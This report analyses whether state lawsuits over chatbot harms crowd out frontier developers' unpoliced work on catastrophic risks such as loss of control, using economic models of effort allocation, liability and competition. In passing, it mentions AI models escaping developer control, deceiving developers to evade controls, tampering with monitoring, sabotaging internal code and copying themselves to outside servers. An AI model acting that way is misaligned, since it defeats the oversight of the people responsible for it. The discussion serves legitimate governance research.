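# Does enforcement of some AI risks crowd out safety work that no agency enforces?

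## The question and the terms it needs

Companies that train advanced AI models work on many risks, but public authorities can enforce rules about only some of them. Enforcing those rules may draw effort away from the other risks, or it may have no effect on that work. Suppose a developer's safety team has one more engineer and assigns her to stop the company's chatbot from encouraging self-harm in teenagers, a problem that a state attorney general is investigating. She could instead have worked on the chance that a model escapes its operators' control while running in the company's own research systems, which no agency has the power to inspect.

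The investigation has taken an engineer away from loss-of-control work only if she would otherwise have done that work. Without the attorney general, the team might have given her some other product complaint to fix, or perhaps the company paid for the extra post only because its lawyers were worried. In either of those cases, the loss-of-control work is as thinly staffed as it would have been anyway. An outsider can't tell from the staff list which of these three things happened.

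States have already acted on the chatbot half of the example. In June 2026 several states subpoenaed OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over the safety of its users, according to PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). Phillips (2026) reports in *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults* that by October eight states had sued the company under their consumer-protection laws. Another suit, over harm to children, followed on 17 November, and the press release, Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026), gives its amount as $2.035 billion. Whoever sets OpenAI's budget can therefore link that risk to specific lawsuits and a dollar figure.

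### Policed and unpoliced risks

In this report, a risk is *policed* if some authority can inspect the work, order changes or impose penalties, and *unpoliced* if no authority can act on it before harm occurs. A catastrophe would lead to lawsuits and probably prosecutions, and that prospect may well influence a firm. The risk is still unpoliced if nobody outside the firm can make it change course before the harm occurs.

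Many real cases fall in between. California's 2025 law on advanced AI (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) requires the largest developers to publish their protocols for managing catastrophic risk and follow them, or face civil penalties. A developer that promised a test and then skipped it would be breaking the law. But Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found no provision in the law that lets the state independently verify what a developer reports about its internal models. The state can therefore enforce a developer's promises, but it mostly doesn't police the hazards those promises are meant to address.

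How much of a budget an enforced risk draws depends on its *enforcement salience*, meaning how likely, how severe and how soon a penalty seems to the people who set that budget. The definition refers to perceived penalties, which may differ from actual ones. In the standard economic account, which goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime, a firm weighs the gain from breaking a rule against the expected penalty, which is the probability of a penalty times its size. On that account, a fine should change a firm's behavior only if it leads the firm to expect more or larger fines later.

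In *Can Punishment Generate Specific Deterrence without Updating?*, Earnhart and Friesen (2012) asked managers at 268 American chemical plants how they would respond to a fine that left the odds and size of the next fine unchanged. The managers said they would try harder, although under the standard account of deterrence they would have had no reason to. The likely explanation is that people judge how often something happens by how easily they can recall a case, and a recent fine is easy to recall. The managers' answers were about an imaginary plant, not actual spending, but they suggest that a firm's sense of danger can change when the danger itself has not.

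Firms hear less reliably about penalties against other firms. For *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005) picked eight cases that the US Environmental Protection Agency had publicised and telephoned officials at 233 firms in the same industries. Only 42 percent recognised the case from their own industry, but 89 percent could identify some enforcement action against another firm, and 63 percent said they had acted on such news. In *Motivating Management*, Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2004) interviewed managers at electroplating and chemical plants and found that steady inspection mattered more than single penalties, and that large firms worried less about deterrence than small ones did. The difference by size is a reason for some caution in applying these findings to AI, since the leading developers are large.

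The *nearest enforcer* is the authority that a firm thinks is most likely to act against it soon. The phrase is not an established term in the literature. For a chemical plant, it might be the environmental agency. For a chatbot company in late 2026, it is probably a state attorney general, though this is a guess because the answer depends on what the company's managers believe.

### Why catastrophic AI risks are hard to police

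A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's statute sets the cutoff at models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and many of its duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. A *safety framework* is the document in which a frontier developer states which severe risks it tests for and what it will do about them. The statute sets a high threshold for severity, counting a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, for example through expert help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control.

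Events on that scale are rare, and enforcement usually starts after someone has been harmed, because a hazard that has not yet hurt anyone has no plaintiff. Several states began investigating the chatbot company Character.AI after a 2024 lawsuit over a child's suicide, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, traces the neglect of rare catastrophes partly to an "unavailability heuristic", the reverse of the chemical managers' reaction, in which people discount a danger when they can't remember a case of it. There have been smaller warnings, however. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI models have already exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission.

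Catastrophic harm is also delayed. A release date may be weeks away, while the damage from a badly controlled model may come years later or never. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) attributes this mismatch in timing to fierce competition for market dominance. An agency that wanted to penalise a developer for skipping a test this year would have no injury to cite.

Most of the evidence is inside the firm. *Internal use* means a developer running a model in its own research, testing or operations, before or without public release. Outsiders can learn about a released product without its maker's cooperation, because users complain, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper observe that a model in internal use produces none of this information, so regulators cannot independently determine which systems exist or what they can do. Nuclear regulators, by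 contrast, keep inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines internal use by task instead of by release status, so it includes a model that the public can also buy if the company uses it for privileged work such as generating training data. Including such models is sensible, since a model on public sale can still do damage from a privileged position inside the company.

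A *critical safety incident* is an event that frontier developers must report under the California, New York and Illinois laws. Three of the four branches of California's definition require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Apart from regular summaries of internal-use risk, which developers write themselves, California mainly receives reports of things that have already gone wrong. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in the other two states, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's law and most of Illinois's take effect only on 1 January 2027, according to two law-firm bulletins, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and WSGR Data Advisor.

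### Three claims that sound alike

It is easy to slide between the following:

1. Firms do little about unpoliced risks.
2. Firms do less about unpoliced risks than society would want.
3. Firms do less about unpoliced risks *because* authorities enforce rules about other risks.

*Crowding out* occurs when enforcement on one AI risk reduces safety work on another that no agency polices. If that work would be low regardless of enforcement elsewhere, the problem is *baseline neglect*. *Spillover* is the broader term for any change, up or down, that enforcement on one risk causes in effort on another. Some spillovers would be welcome. For example, engineers who build better logs to answer a subpoena might later use them to catch a model tampering with its own monitoring.

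A little notation keeps the claims apart. Let $E$ be the work a firm now does on some unpoliced risk, and let $E^*$ be the amount that would be best for society. Let $E_0$ be the amount the firm would do if nobody were enforcing rules about the other risk and everything else were the same. "Firms do little" is a claim about the size of $E$. "Less than society would want" means $E < E^*$. Crowding out means $E < E_0$. The total shortfall then splits in two:

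$$E^* - E = (E^* - E_0) + (E_0 - E)$$

Crowding out is the reduction in unenforced safety work that enforcement causes. Suppose a company has 6 engineers working on loss of control, would have had 8 without an investigation, and should have 40. Crowding out explains 2 of the 34 missing engineers, and the company would have been 32 short even without the investigation. Crowding out can also happen without a shortfall. If an investigation led the company to go from 60 engineers to 50, it would still have more than the 40 it needs.

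### What the evidence has to show

A count of papers is enough to support the claim that firms do little, but not to explain why. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, sorted 1,178 safety and reliability papers by researchers at five AI companies and six universities. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters in deployed products, such as persuasion, misinformation and medical use. The companies concentrated increasingly on work done before release, namely testing and alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend. Lawsuits over deployed chatbots had already begun, so legal pressure might have been expected to shift research toward deployed products instead. The count may miss the effect of that pressure, because a company can fix its chatbot without writing a paper about it, and because the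 count stops in March 2025, before the states' suits of 2026.

The claim about what society would want also needs an estimate of the harm outsiders could suffer and of what prevention would cost. Such estimates are unreliable for events that have never happened, so support for the claim comes mostly from arguments about incentives. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues that market incentives will likely push developers to underinvest in safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly argues that competition may force a trade-off between releasing products faster and reducing risk. These arguments are good, but they would apply equally in a country with no attorneys general, so they don't support the claim that enforcing some risks crowds out work on others.

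Measuring crowding out requires a comparison with $E_0$, what the firm would have done without the enforcement, which nobody observes directly. The natural substitute is to take two similar developers, only one of which receives a subpoena, and compare how the number of loss-of-control staff changes at each. But attorneys general don't pick targets at random. They may target the company with the most users, which may also be under the most commercial pressure, and that pressure alone could reduce its long-term safety work. Also, if AI companies resemble the firms that Thornton and colleagues surveyed, many of them will react to a case against a rival, and the comparison will then understate the effect of the enforcement.

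The comparison also has to remove only the enforcement and leave the scandal in place. A child's death brings reporters and angry parents as well as investigators. Thornton and colleagues review much research in which firms comply out of duty or concern for their reputation and see legal penalties as a remote worry. If news coverage alone would have led the company to move its engineer to the chatbot, the investigation did not crowd out any other work.

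Neither of the pollution surveys settles whether enforcement crowds out unenforced work. In one, 63 percent of firms reported acting on news of penalties, but the survey had no comparison group, and its write-up disclaims any rigorous test. Earnhart and Friesen isolated the effect of a penalty by holding the odds and size of future fines fixed, but they asked only about effort on wastewater, which was what the fine was for. A test of crowding out would need a comparison like theirs and a measure of unenforced work. Company records could sometimes supply that measure. A memo recording that two people had moved from loss-of-control work to the subpoena response would be unusually direct evidence, although we would still need to know whether the company refilled their posts.

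## How a firm divides safety effort between policed and unpoliced risks

A firm can roughly estimate the value of work that reduces a policed risk by using the expected penalty, the idea from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974). If OpenAI's managers thought that a suit like the $2.035 billion one from November had a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding, the expected penalty would be about $100 million. A change to ChatGPT that removed the risk of such a suit would be worth up to that much to the company.

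Becker showed that someone who dislikes risk responds more to a rise in the fine than to an equal percentage rise in the chance of conviction. A cautious company could therefore respond more to a remote chance of a very large judgment than to a likelier, smaller one with the same average cost.

The expected penalty for one offence doesn't by itself explain why a firm would do less about an unpoliced risk after an authority acted on another. Becker noted in a footnote that the number of offences of one kind also depends partly on the penalties for competing offences, since offenders switch between them. For safety work, we need to know what connects a firm's efforts on the two risks.

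### Teachers, builders and unmeasured work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. In one example, a teacher works on basic skills, which tests measure, and higher-order thinking, which they don't. The teacher adds effort to each until the benefit of a little more no longer exceeds the burden. A bonus for test scores draws effort away from higher-order thinking if more drilling makes that teaching harder to fit in, but increases effort on both if drilling makes it easier.

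The teachers in this model do some of the unrewarded teaching because people enjoy their work up to a point. An AI developer may likewise do some loss-of-control work that nobody requires.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the more a rewarded task draws a worker's attention away from other tasks, the smaller the bonus the employer should pay for it. The best bonus can be zero even when the employer measures the rewarded task perfectly. Their extreme case is a builder renovating a house, who can give attention either to finishing on time or to care and courtesy, which the owner values but can't measure. If the builder has a fixed amount of attention and can divide it freely, any bonus for punctuality reduces the care to nothing, so the owner does best to pay a flat fee.

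In the AI case, a state attorney general is roughly like the employer in the model, and the developer is like the teacher. But the model's employer considers all the tasks when setting the bonus. An attorney general who sues over harm to teenagers is enforcing consumer law, and has no particular reason to ask for less money in order to protect the developer's loss-of-control team.

### A model with two risks

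A small model with one firm and two risks makes the connection exact. Let $a$ be the firm's effort on a policed risk, such as chatbot harm to teenagers, and $b$ its effort on an unpoliced one, such as loss of control during internal use. The firm picks both, with neither below zero, to make this sum as large as possible:

$$v_a a + v_b b - \frac{a^2}{2} - \frac{b^2}{2} - k a b$$

Here $v_a$ is the value to the firm of one more unit of effort on the policed risk. It includes avoiding penalties and bad press, and keeping customers. The corresponding value for the unpoliced risk, $v_b$, can be above zero even without enforcement, because staff may care about the risk or managers may worry about the firm's reputation. For catastrophic risks, though, there are several reasons to expect $v_b$ to be low.

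The squared terms are costs that make each further unit of effort cost more than the last, as happens when a team has fixed the easy problems and moves on to the hard ones. The last term is the interaction between the two kinds of work. Each unit of $a$ changes the cost of the next unit of $b$ by $k$, a number between −1 and 1. The two compete when $k$ is positive, and each lowers the cost of the other when $k$ is negative.

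The firm adds effort on each risk until the last unit costs what it is worth. Evans, Gilpatric and Shimshack (2017), in *Enforcement Spillovers*, use the same condition for factories, which pollute until the savings from a little more pollution equal the extra penalty they expect. For the two risks, it gives

$$v_a = a + k b \qquad \text{and} \qquad v_b = b + k a$$

The first equation means that $a = v_a - k b$. Putting this into the second gives $v_b = b + k v_a - k^2 b$, and so

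$$b = \frac{v_b - k v_a}{1 - k^2}$$

If this is negative, the firm sets $b$ to zero. The denominator is always positive, so a rise in $v_a$ lowers $b$ when $k$ is positive and raises it when $k$ is negative.

Suppose $v_b = 1$, and an investigation raises $v_a$ from 1 to 1.5. The last column below shows the effect of a stronger investigation.

| Interaction $k$ | $b$ when $v_a = 1$ | $b$ when $v_a = 1.5$ | $b$ when $v_a = 2$ |
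|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (work competes) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0 (no interaction) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 (work helps) | 2 | 2.33 | 2.67 |

With $k = 0.5$, the investigation halves the firm's work on unpoliced risks, and a strong enough investigation ends that work. With $k = 0$ the work doesn't change, and with $k = -0.5$ it grows. Crowding out therefore happens only when $k$ is positive. These values of $k$ are illustrations, not estimates for any company.

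When the two kinds of work compete, total effort $a + b$ still goes up. It rises from 1.33 to 1.67 with $k = 0.5$, while $b$ falls by half. So a developer could truthfully report record safety spending in a year when its loss-of-control work shrank.

Baseline neglect appears in the model as a low $v_b$. If $k = 0.5$, $v_a = 1$ and $v_b = 0.5$, then $b = 0$ before any investigation begins, and an investigation can't reduce it further. Crowding out can happen only at a firm that would otherwise do some of the unpoliced work, so it can remove the most work at the developers with the largest voluntary programmes. In this example, if customer anger alone were enough to raise $v_a$ to 1, it would reduce the unpoliced work to zero without any enforcement.

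Enforcement might also change $v_b$, which the table holds fixed. Evans and colleagues found that a water-pollution penalty on one American factory was followed by less pollution at factories in other industries under the same state regulator. Managers there seem to have taken the penalty as a sign that the regulator was tough in general. A developer facing suits over its chatbot might likewise decide that states will be quick to sue or legislate over other harms, and do more about those too. To cancel the crowding out, $v_b$ has to rise by $k$ times the rise in $v_a$. In the example with $k = 0.5$, that means a rise of 0.25.

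Two related models of AI regulation, in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) and *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), describe how safety effort divides between the developer of a general-purpose model and the companies that build products on it. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, a rule that makes the developer do more leads the product companies to do less, because the developer's work counts toward the level of safety those companies are aiming for. Both papers treat safety as a single quantity, so neither can represent a company dropping one kind of safety work to do another.

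### What makes the two kinds of work compete

In the builder's case, hours are interchangeable, so the cost depends only on their total. That cost is $(a+b)^2/2 = a^2/2 + b^2/2 + ab$, which means $k = 1$. The formula for $b$ then divides by zero, and the firm puts all its effort into whichever risk has the higher value. Hours on real safety teams are less interchangeable. For example, a lawyer who answers subpoenas would not otherwise be studying how models deceive their developers.

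Competition is more likely when both jobs need people with the same rare skills. An engineer who can design a convincing test of a model's behaviour is useful both in a legal case about self-harm and in research on loss of control. A positive $k$ means that if a firm assigns its best such engineers to the legal case, the remaining work goes more slowly or needs expensive new hires.

Senior attention is scarce as well. Earnhart and Friesen describe a 1990 study in which Scholz and Gray modelled firms regulated by the US workplace-safety agency as having limited attention. Penalties strongly affected the firms that received them, and Scholz and Gray attributed much of this effect to surprise. A board with two hours a quarter for safety may well spend both on an unexpected lawsuit.

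Holmstrom and Milgrom advised employers to group tasks by how easy they are to measure, giving the measurable ones to one worker and the rest to another. A developer that puts loss-of-control research in a separate team does something similar, and its researchers are less likely to spend their week answering subpoenas. The separation doesn't protect the team's budget, because the same executives still fund both it and the team that works on policed risks.

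Liu (2012), in *Analysis of Firm Compliance with Multiple Environmental Regulations*, lists reasons why complying with one pollution programme might make it cheaper to comply with another. A plant may buy equipment that helps with both, hire people whose expertise carries over, or switch to cleaner materials that reduce emissions of every kind. Liu thought the effect could go either way, and it seems to. Liu's national data suggested that programmes compete, while an earlier study of Michigan plants suggested that work under one helps with another.

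Work to reduce one risk can also reduce another. Shimshack and Ward (2008), in *Enforcement and over-compliance*, explain that paper mills treat their wastewater with microorganisms, which remove both suspended solids and the organic matter that uses up a river's oxygen. A mill that improves this process to meet its limit on one of these pollutants also reduces the other at little extra cost.

The closest equivalents at an AI developer are probably monitoring, security and testing tools. Besides the logs mentioned earlier, these include access controls that keep users' conversations private and may also make it harder for a model to reach systems it shouldn't. Software that runs thousands of test conversations with simulated teenagers could, with some changes, also test for deception.

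But much of the work on chatbots doesn't help with other risks. For example, a filter that blocks conversations about suicide doesn't stop a model from sabotaging code inside the company. So $k$ is unlikely to be one number for a whole firm. It depends on what the authority asks for, and it can change sign over time, because engineers building a shared tool can't do other work until they finish it.

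### When the budget can't grow

Suppose now that the board fixes the total at $M$ units of effort, so that $a + b = M$. Every unit that goes to the policed risk must come from the other one, whatever the value of $k$. The firm chooses only the split, and it moves effort across until the last unit is equally useful on either side:

$$v_a - a - k b = v_b - b - k a$$

Rearranging gives $a - b = (v_a - v_b)/(1-k)$, and combining this with the fixed total gives

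$$b = \frac{M}{2} - \frac{v_a - v_b}{2(1-k)}$$

When a cap keeps the firm from increasing its total safety work, $b$ falls whenever $v_a$ rises, for every $k$ between −1 and 1, as long as the firm does some of both kinds of work. With $k = -0.5$, the investigation raised $b$ from 2 to 2.33 when there was no cap. If the board caps the total at 4, the amount the firm was already doing, $b$ falls to 1.83. Capping total cost rather than the number of people also lowers $b$, because a firm that is already spending its whole budget well can't do more about one risk without doing less about the other.

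When a firm moves an engineer from loss-of-control work to the chatbot case, protection against loss of control may shrink less than the hours spent on it. If a fifth of her work on the case also helps with loss of control, the move takes the equivalent of four-fifths of an engineer away from that risk.

At almost any company, even one that is growing fast, the safety budget is close to fixed for the first few weeks after a subpoena, because recruiting and training a specialist takes longer than that. After that, growth can undo some of the damage. With $k = 0$, the investigation raises the total effort the firm wants from 2 to 2.5. While the budget is capped at 2, $b$ drops from 1 to 0.75. If the budget doubles every year, it passes 2.5 after about four months, and $b$ returns to 1.

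Growth doesn't help in the same way when the work competes for reasons other than budget. With $k = 0.5$, the firm chooses $b = 0.33$ even with an unlimited budget. More revenue doesn't give a board more time, and it can't quickly increase the number of people who know how to test a model for deception. It also tends to bring more users, and so more complaints for attorneys general to investigate.

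Crowding out is also harder to see in a growing company. Suppose a loss-of-control team grows from 8 people to 12 during an investigation, but would have grown to 15 without it. The team has three fewer people because of enforcement, but a chart of its size would show only an increase.

### Penalties as managers see them

Enforcement salience enters the model through $v_a$. Earnhart and Friesen's survey of chemical plants gives an idea of how far managers depart from Becker's calculation. They asked managers about maintenance that would cost $10,000 a year and cut the chance of a $10,000 fine from 10 percent to 1 percent, saving $900 on average. A firm that compared only the cost with the expected fine would turn it down, yet 87 percent of managers said their plant would pay for it.

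After the imaginary fine, with the same odds and costs, 92 percent of the managers chose the maintenance. Twenty switched to it and seven switched away. Controlling for differences between the plants, Earnhart and Friesen estimated that the fine raised the probability of choosing maintenance by less than 2 percentage points. Recent punishment had a small effect, but most of these managers wanted to do the work anyway.

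The effect looks much larger in records of what plants did. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, followed 217 large American pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. The mills reported 423 violations of their water pollution limits, and regulators issued only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000. In the year after a mill was fined, the probability of a violation across the state fell by about 64 percent. In the second year the reduction was about 27 percent.

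The fined mill improved only slightly more than its neighbours, and the difference could have been chance. Shimshack and Ward therefore attribute the effect to the regulator's reputation. A fine on a neighbour doesn't change a mill's own record, but it may persuade the mill's managers that the regulator is willing to punish. The change in behaviour was modest because only about two percent of mills were in violation in an average month.

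Shimshack and Ward inferred managers' beliefs from the pollution records. Thornton and colleagues asked managers directly in a telephone survey, and the results fit the theory less well. The typical manager put the chance of detecting a serious violation at 70 percent. But of those who guessed the fine in a real case, 68 percent guessed too low by roughly a factor of ten. Managers who knew of more penalties did not, for the most part, think punishment more likely, and those who thought detection and a fine more likely were not significantly more likely to have acted.

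Being able to describe particular cases did predict action. For each case a manager could describe, up to two, the odds that the firm had responded to such news were about 2.7 times as high. Thornton and colleagues suggest that news of a penalty works mainly as a reminder to check that existing routines are working, and as reassurance that competitors who cheat get caught. This seems to me the better reading of their data, and it suggests that salient enforcement affects firms more by drawing managers' attention than by changing their calculations about penalties.

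The difference affects how much other work a penalty might displace. In the same survey, 57 percent of firms had reviewed their environmental programmes in response to such news, while 32 percent had installed new equipment. A review may occupy a few staff for a week, but a permanent child safety team would compete with other safety work every year.

Gunningham and colleagues found that large firms worry less about deterrence, but this may matter less for AI developers than it seems. Among the firms that Thornton and colleagues telephoned, those with at least 100 employees had about 3.5 times the odds of having acted on news of a penalty. Large firms may respond more even though they worry less, perhaps because they have compliance staff to follow such news.

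The effect of a single penalty may also fade, as it did at the mills. Suppose a fine raises $v_a$ from 1 to 1.5, and the increase shrinks in the second year in the same proportion as the mills' response did. Then $v_a$ falls back to about 1.2, and with $k = 0.5$ the unpoliced work recovers from 0.33 to about 0.53.

OpenAI has had less time than that between cases, since states acted against it in June, October and November 2026. But these actions were subpoenas and lawsuits, not fines, and formal orders and notices without fines had no detectable effect on violations among the mills. A $2 billion lawsuit is a more serious threat than a notice to a paper mill, and OpenAI may well be responding to it already. The mills' response to fines would be a better guide to OpenAI's behavior if a court made the company pay.

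## Other reasons a firm may neglect catastrophic risk

A firm may do little about a catastrophic risk simply because doing more is worth little to it (a low $v_b$ in the two-risk model). The usual explanations for this baseline neglect concern the firm's size, who gets hurt, competition, time and doubt.

### Losses larger than the firm

A firm is *judgment-proof* if it can't pay the full damages that a court awards against it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability just like one that brings $30,000. Let $x$ be the cost of taking care, $p(x)$ the chance of an accident, $L$ the harm it would do and $W$ the firm's worth. Society does best with the level of care that minimises

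$$x + p(x)L$$

while a firm that is liable for all the harm it causes, and is indifferent to risk, minimises

$$x + p(x)\min(L, W)$$

Suppose a safety measure would cut the chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The measure is worth $5 billion to society, but only $0.8 billion to a firm worth $800 billion, since $800 billion is the most the firm can lose. If the measure costs $2 billion, the firm won't pay for it, even though society would gain a net $3 billion. Such a firm may also enter a dangerous business that it should have stayed out of. Shavell's example is an electric utility that has only $100 million to lose and therefore builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage.

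These figures assume strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it was careless, and Shavell showed that this makes the problem less severe. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent without the measure and 0.9 percent with it, and a court would treat leaving it out as negligence. Skipping the measure then exposes the firm to an expected loss of $8 billion, and adopting it removes that liability, so the measure is worth its $2 billion cost. But the court has to know what a careful developer would have done, and the industry has no settled standard for keeping a model under control.

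*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds little sign of the traditional judgment-proof problem among the major AI developers. The author considers whether each could survive a $20 billion liability, about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. Several startups plausibly couldn't, and it was unclear whether OpenAI could, even though investors had valued it at $300 billion in March 2025. The author also doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover a major accident. On this view, other distortions matter more. The author works for a company that insures AI products, but had earlier argued that judgment-proofness was the industry's main distortion, which makes the change of mind more persuasive.

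The reply seems right about a $20 billion accident, but a $5 trillion catastrophe would exceed the value of any of these companies. The cap still matters for harms on that scale, and the $800 billion in the example may be too high, because a company's market value could collapse before its victims collected anything.

### Harm to people who aren't customers

Even a firm that could pay for the harm it causes may not have to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Mapping AI Policy* that courts also need a defendant they can identify and reach. If victims could trace only a tenth of the $5 trillion harm to the developer, the safety measure would be worth $0.5 billion to the developer, however rich it was. The $800 billion cap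 would then make no difference, so we can't just add up the effects of the two explanations.

Customers can partly protect themselves by buying from another developer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* therefore expects developers to work hard to stop their models from making things up, since unreliable answers put buyers off. This pressure is weaker when the people harmed are not customers. The paper's example is a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. The victims may never have bought anything from the developer, in which case they can't respond by taking their business elsewhere.

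Safety work can also benefit outsiders. A developer that invents a better way to control models pays the whole cost, and its rivals may then copy the method. The developer therefore has less reason to fund exploratory research than to fix its own product.

### Competition

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models rival companies that build products on one provider's language model, using the example of travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model. Each agency then bargains with the provider over a fee, adds its own safety training and competes for customers. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency, not the provider, suffers the penalty or the loss of reputation.

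More safety data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. In simplified notation, an agency chooses the amount of data $s$ that minimises

$$\frac{D}{s^{\theta}} + c s$$

Here $D$ is what accidents would cost the agency with one unit of data, $c$ is the price of a unit, and $\theta$ measures how quickly accident losses fall as the agency adds data. The agency wants data up to the point where the saving from a little more equals its price, which gives $s = (\theta D/c)^{1/(1+\theta)}$ units. With $\theta = 1$, quadrupling $D$ doubles the amount of data the agency wants.

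Competition leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. But the provider may spend too little. Suppose extra training would cost it $6 million and be worth $1 million to each of ten agencies. If it can bargain for only half of each agency's gain, it would collect only $5 million, so it skips the training. The agencies would be willing to cover the cost together, but each negotiates separately, after the provider has chosen its level of safety.

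The paper explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. In it, the provider profits from safety only because travel agencies will pay for fewer accidents, and a travel agency has little reason to pay extra to stop a model from escaping during the provider's own tests. I therefore expect the provider to have even less incentive to prevent loss of control.

The model has only one provider, so it also can't represent a race between developers. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that such a race may lead developers to cut safety work that brings no market advantage, though they add that one developer may catch a problem that another missed. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, goes further and predicts that firms will release models even when they understand that outsized harms are probable. This is one person's forecast,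 but formal models partly support the general worry.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate. Racing at full speed can remain an equilibrium, meaning that no firm gains by slowing down alone, even when the threshold rises almost as fast as the firms can develop AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the problem into discounting, the hazard each developer imposes on others, and the contest itself. It also cites Fudenberg and Koh (2026), who found that two firms sharing a disaster risk can race forever if the risk is low but won't race if it is high. Competition therefore explains neglect best when firms believe the danger is small.

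### Distant harms and doubtful ones

Firms also discount losses far in the future. Suppose the $5 trillion catastrophe were ten years away. A firm whose investors want a 15 percent annual return would value its $0.8 billion saving at about $0.2 billion today. A government that discounts at 2 percent would value the $5 billion at about $4.1 billion. The measure would then be worth about 20 times as much to society as to the firm, compared with about 6 times if the catastrophe were imminent.

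Managers may look less far ahead than investors do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* quotes John Downer's point in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that managers hold their posts for only a few years and have to satisfy investors every quarter. A startup that is running out of money has a more immediate worry, because falling behind its rivals could put it out of business long before any catastrophe does. But many AI experts think that a catastrophe could come soon, and if they are right, discounting explains much less of the neglect. If the catastrophe is two years away, the firm's saving is still worth about $0.6 billion after discounting.

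A manager may also doubt that the danger is real, or that the proposed measure would reduce it. A manager who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real, and a 30 percent chance that the measure would help if it is, would value the measure at $24 million instead of $0.8 billion. If those odds are right, the measure's value to society also falls, from $5 billion to $150 million. Unlike the other explanations, then, doubt may mean that the low spending is correct. In the earlier notation, $E^*$ would be low as well as $E$.

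Developers may be too skeptical of catastrophic risk. People often round very small probabilities down to zero, and founders of technology startups tend to be overconfident. The company that builds the most powerful systems fastest may also be the one that most underestimates the danger, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Catastrophes are too rare to correct this kind of mistake the way frequent accidents would. Many specialists don't share the developers' doubts. In a survey of machine-learning researchers that the insurance paper cites, 70 percent wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

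### Pressures in the other direction

Some people at these companies care about catastrophic risk even without the threat of a penalty. In 2023, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. In September 2026, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, he called for slowing AI development to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon supported the call. The same beliefs can also intensify the race between companies, because a founder who thinks the winner will decide humanity's future has a strong reason to try to win.

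Employees have bargaining power because their skills are scarce and California doesn't enforce agreements that stop them joining a competitor. After OpenAI's board tried to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 employees threatened to quit unless the board resigned. They were defending Altman rather than a safety programme, but a developer would find it hard to ignore a similar threat over loss of control of AI.

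Reputation gives a developer some reason to prevent a disaster, but less than it might seem. A catastrophe at one company would probably damage trust in all of them, so each wants to protect the industry's reputation but is tempted to leave the work to the others.

Customers, insurers and private plaintiffs mostly push firms to prevent frequent harms. New insurance products for AI cover small and medium accidents, while existing policies typically exclude failures of critical infrastructure and limit the payment for any single claim. The threat of a private lawsuit can deter a firm before anyone is hurt, but Curl and Rozenshtein cite research on crime that finds the certainty of punishment matters far more than its severity. If companies behave the same way, a small chance of a ruinous judgment will influence them less than Becker's account of a cautious offender suggests.

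Pressure from these three groups therefore probably raises $v_a$, the value of work on the more familiar risk, more than it raises $v_b$. Where the two kinds of work compete, the pressure could even reduce work on catastrophic risk.

### What a new law would reveal

Suppose a new law on chatbots and children takes effect at a developer that already does some loss-of-control work. If enforcement crowds out that work, the amount of work should fall below its earlier trend. Under the rival explanations, it should continue on that trend, whether rising or falling.

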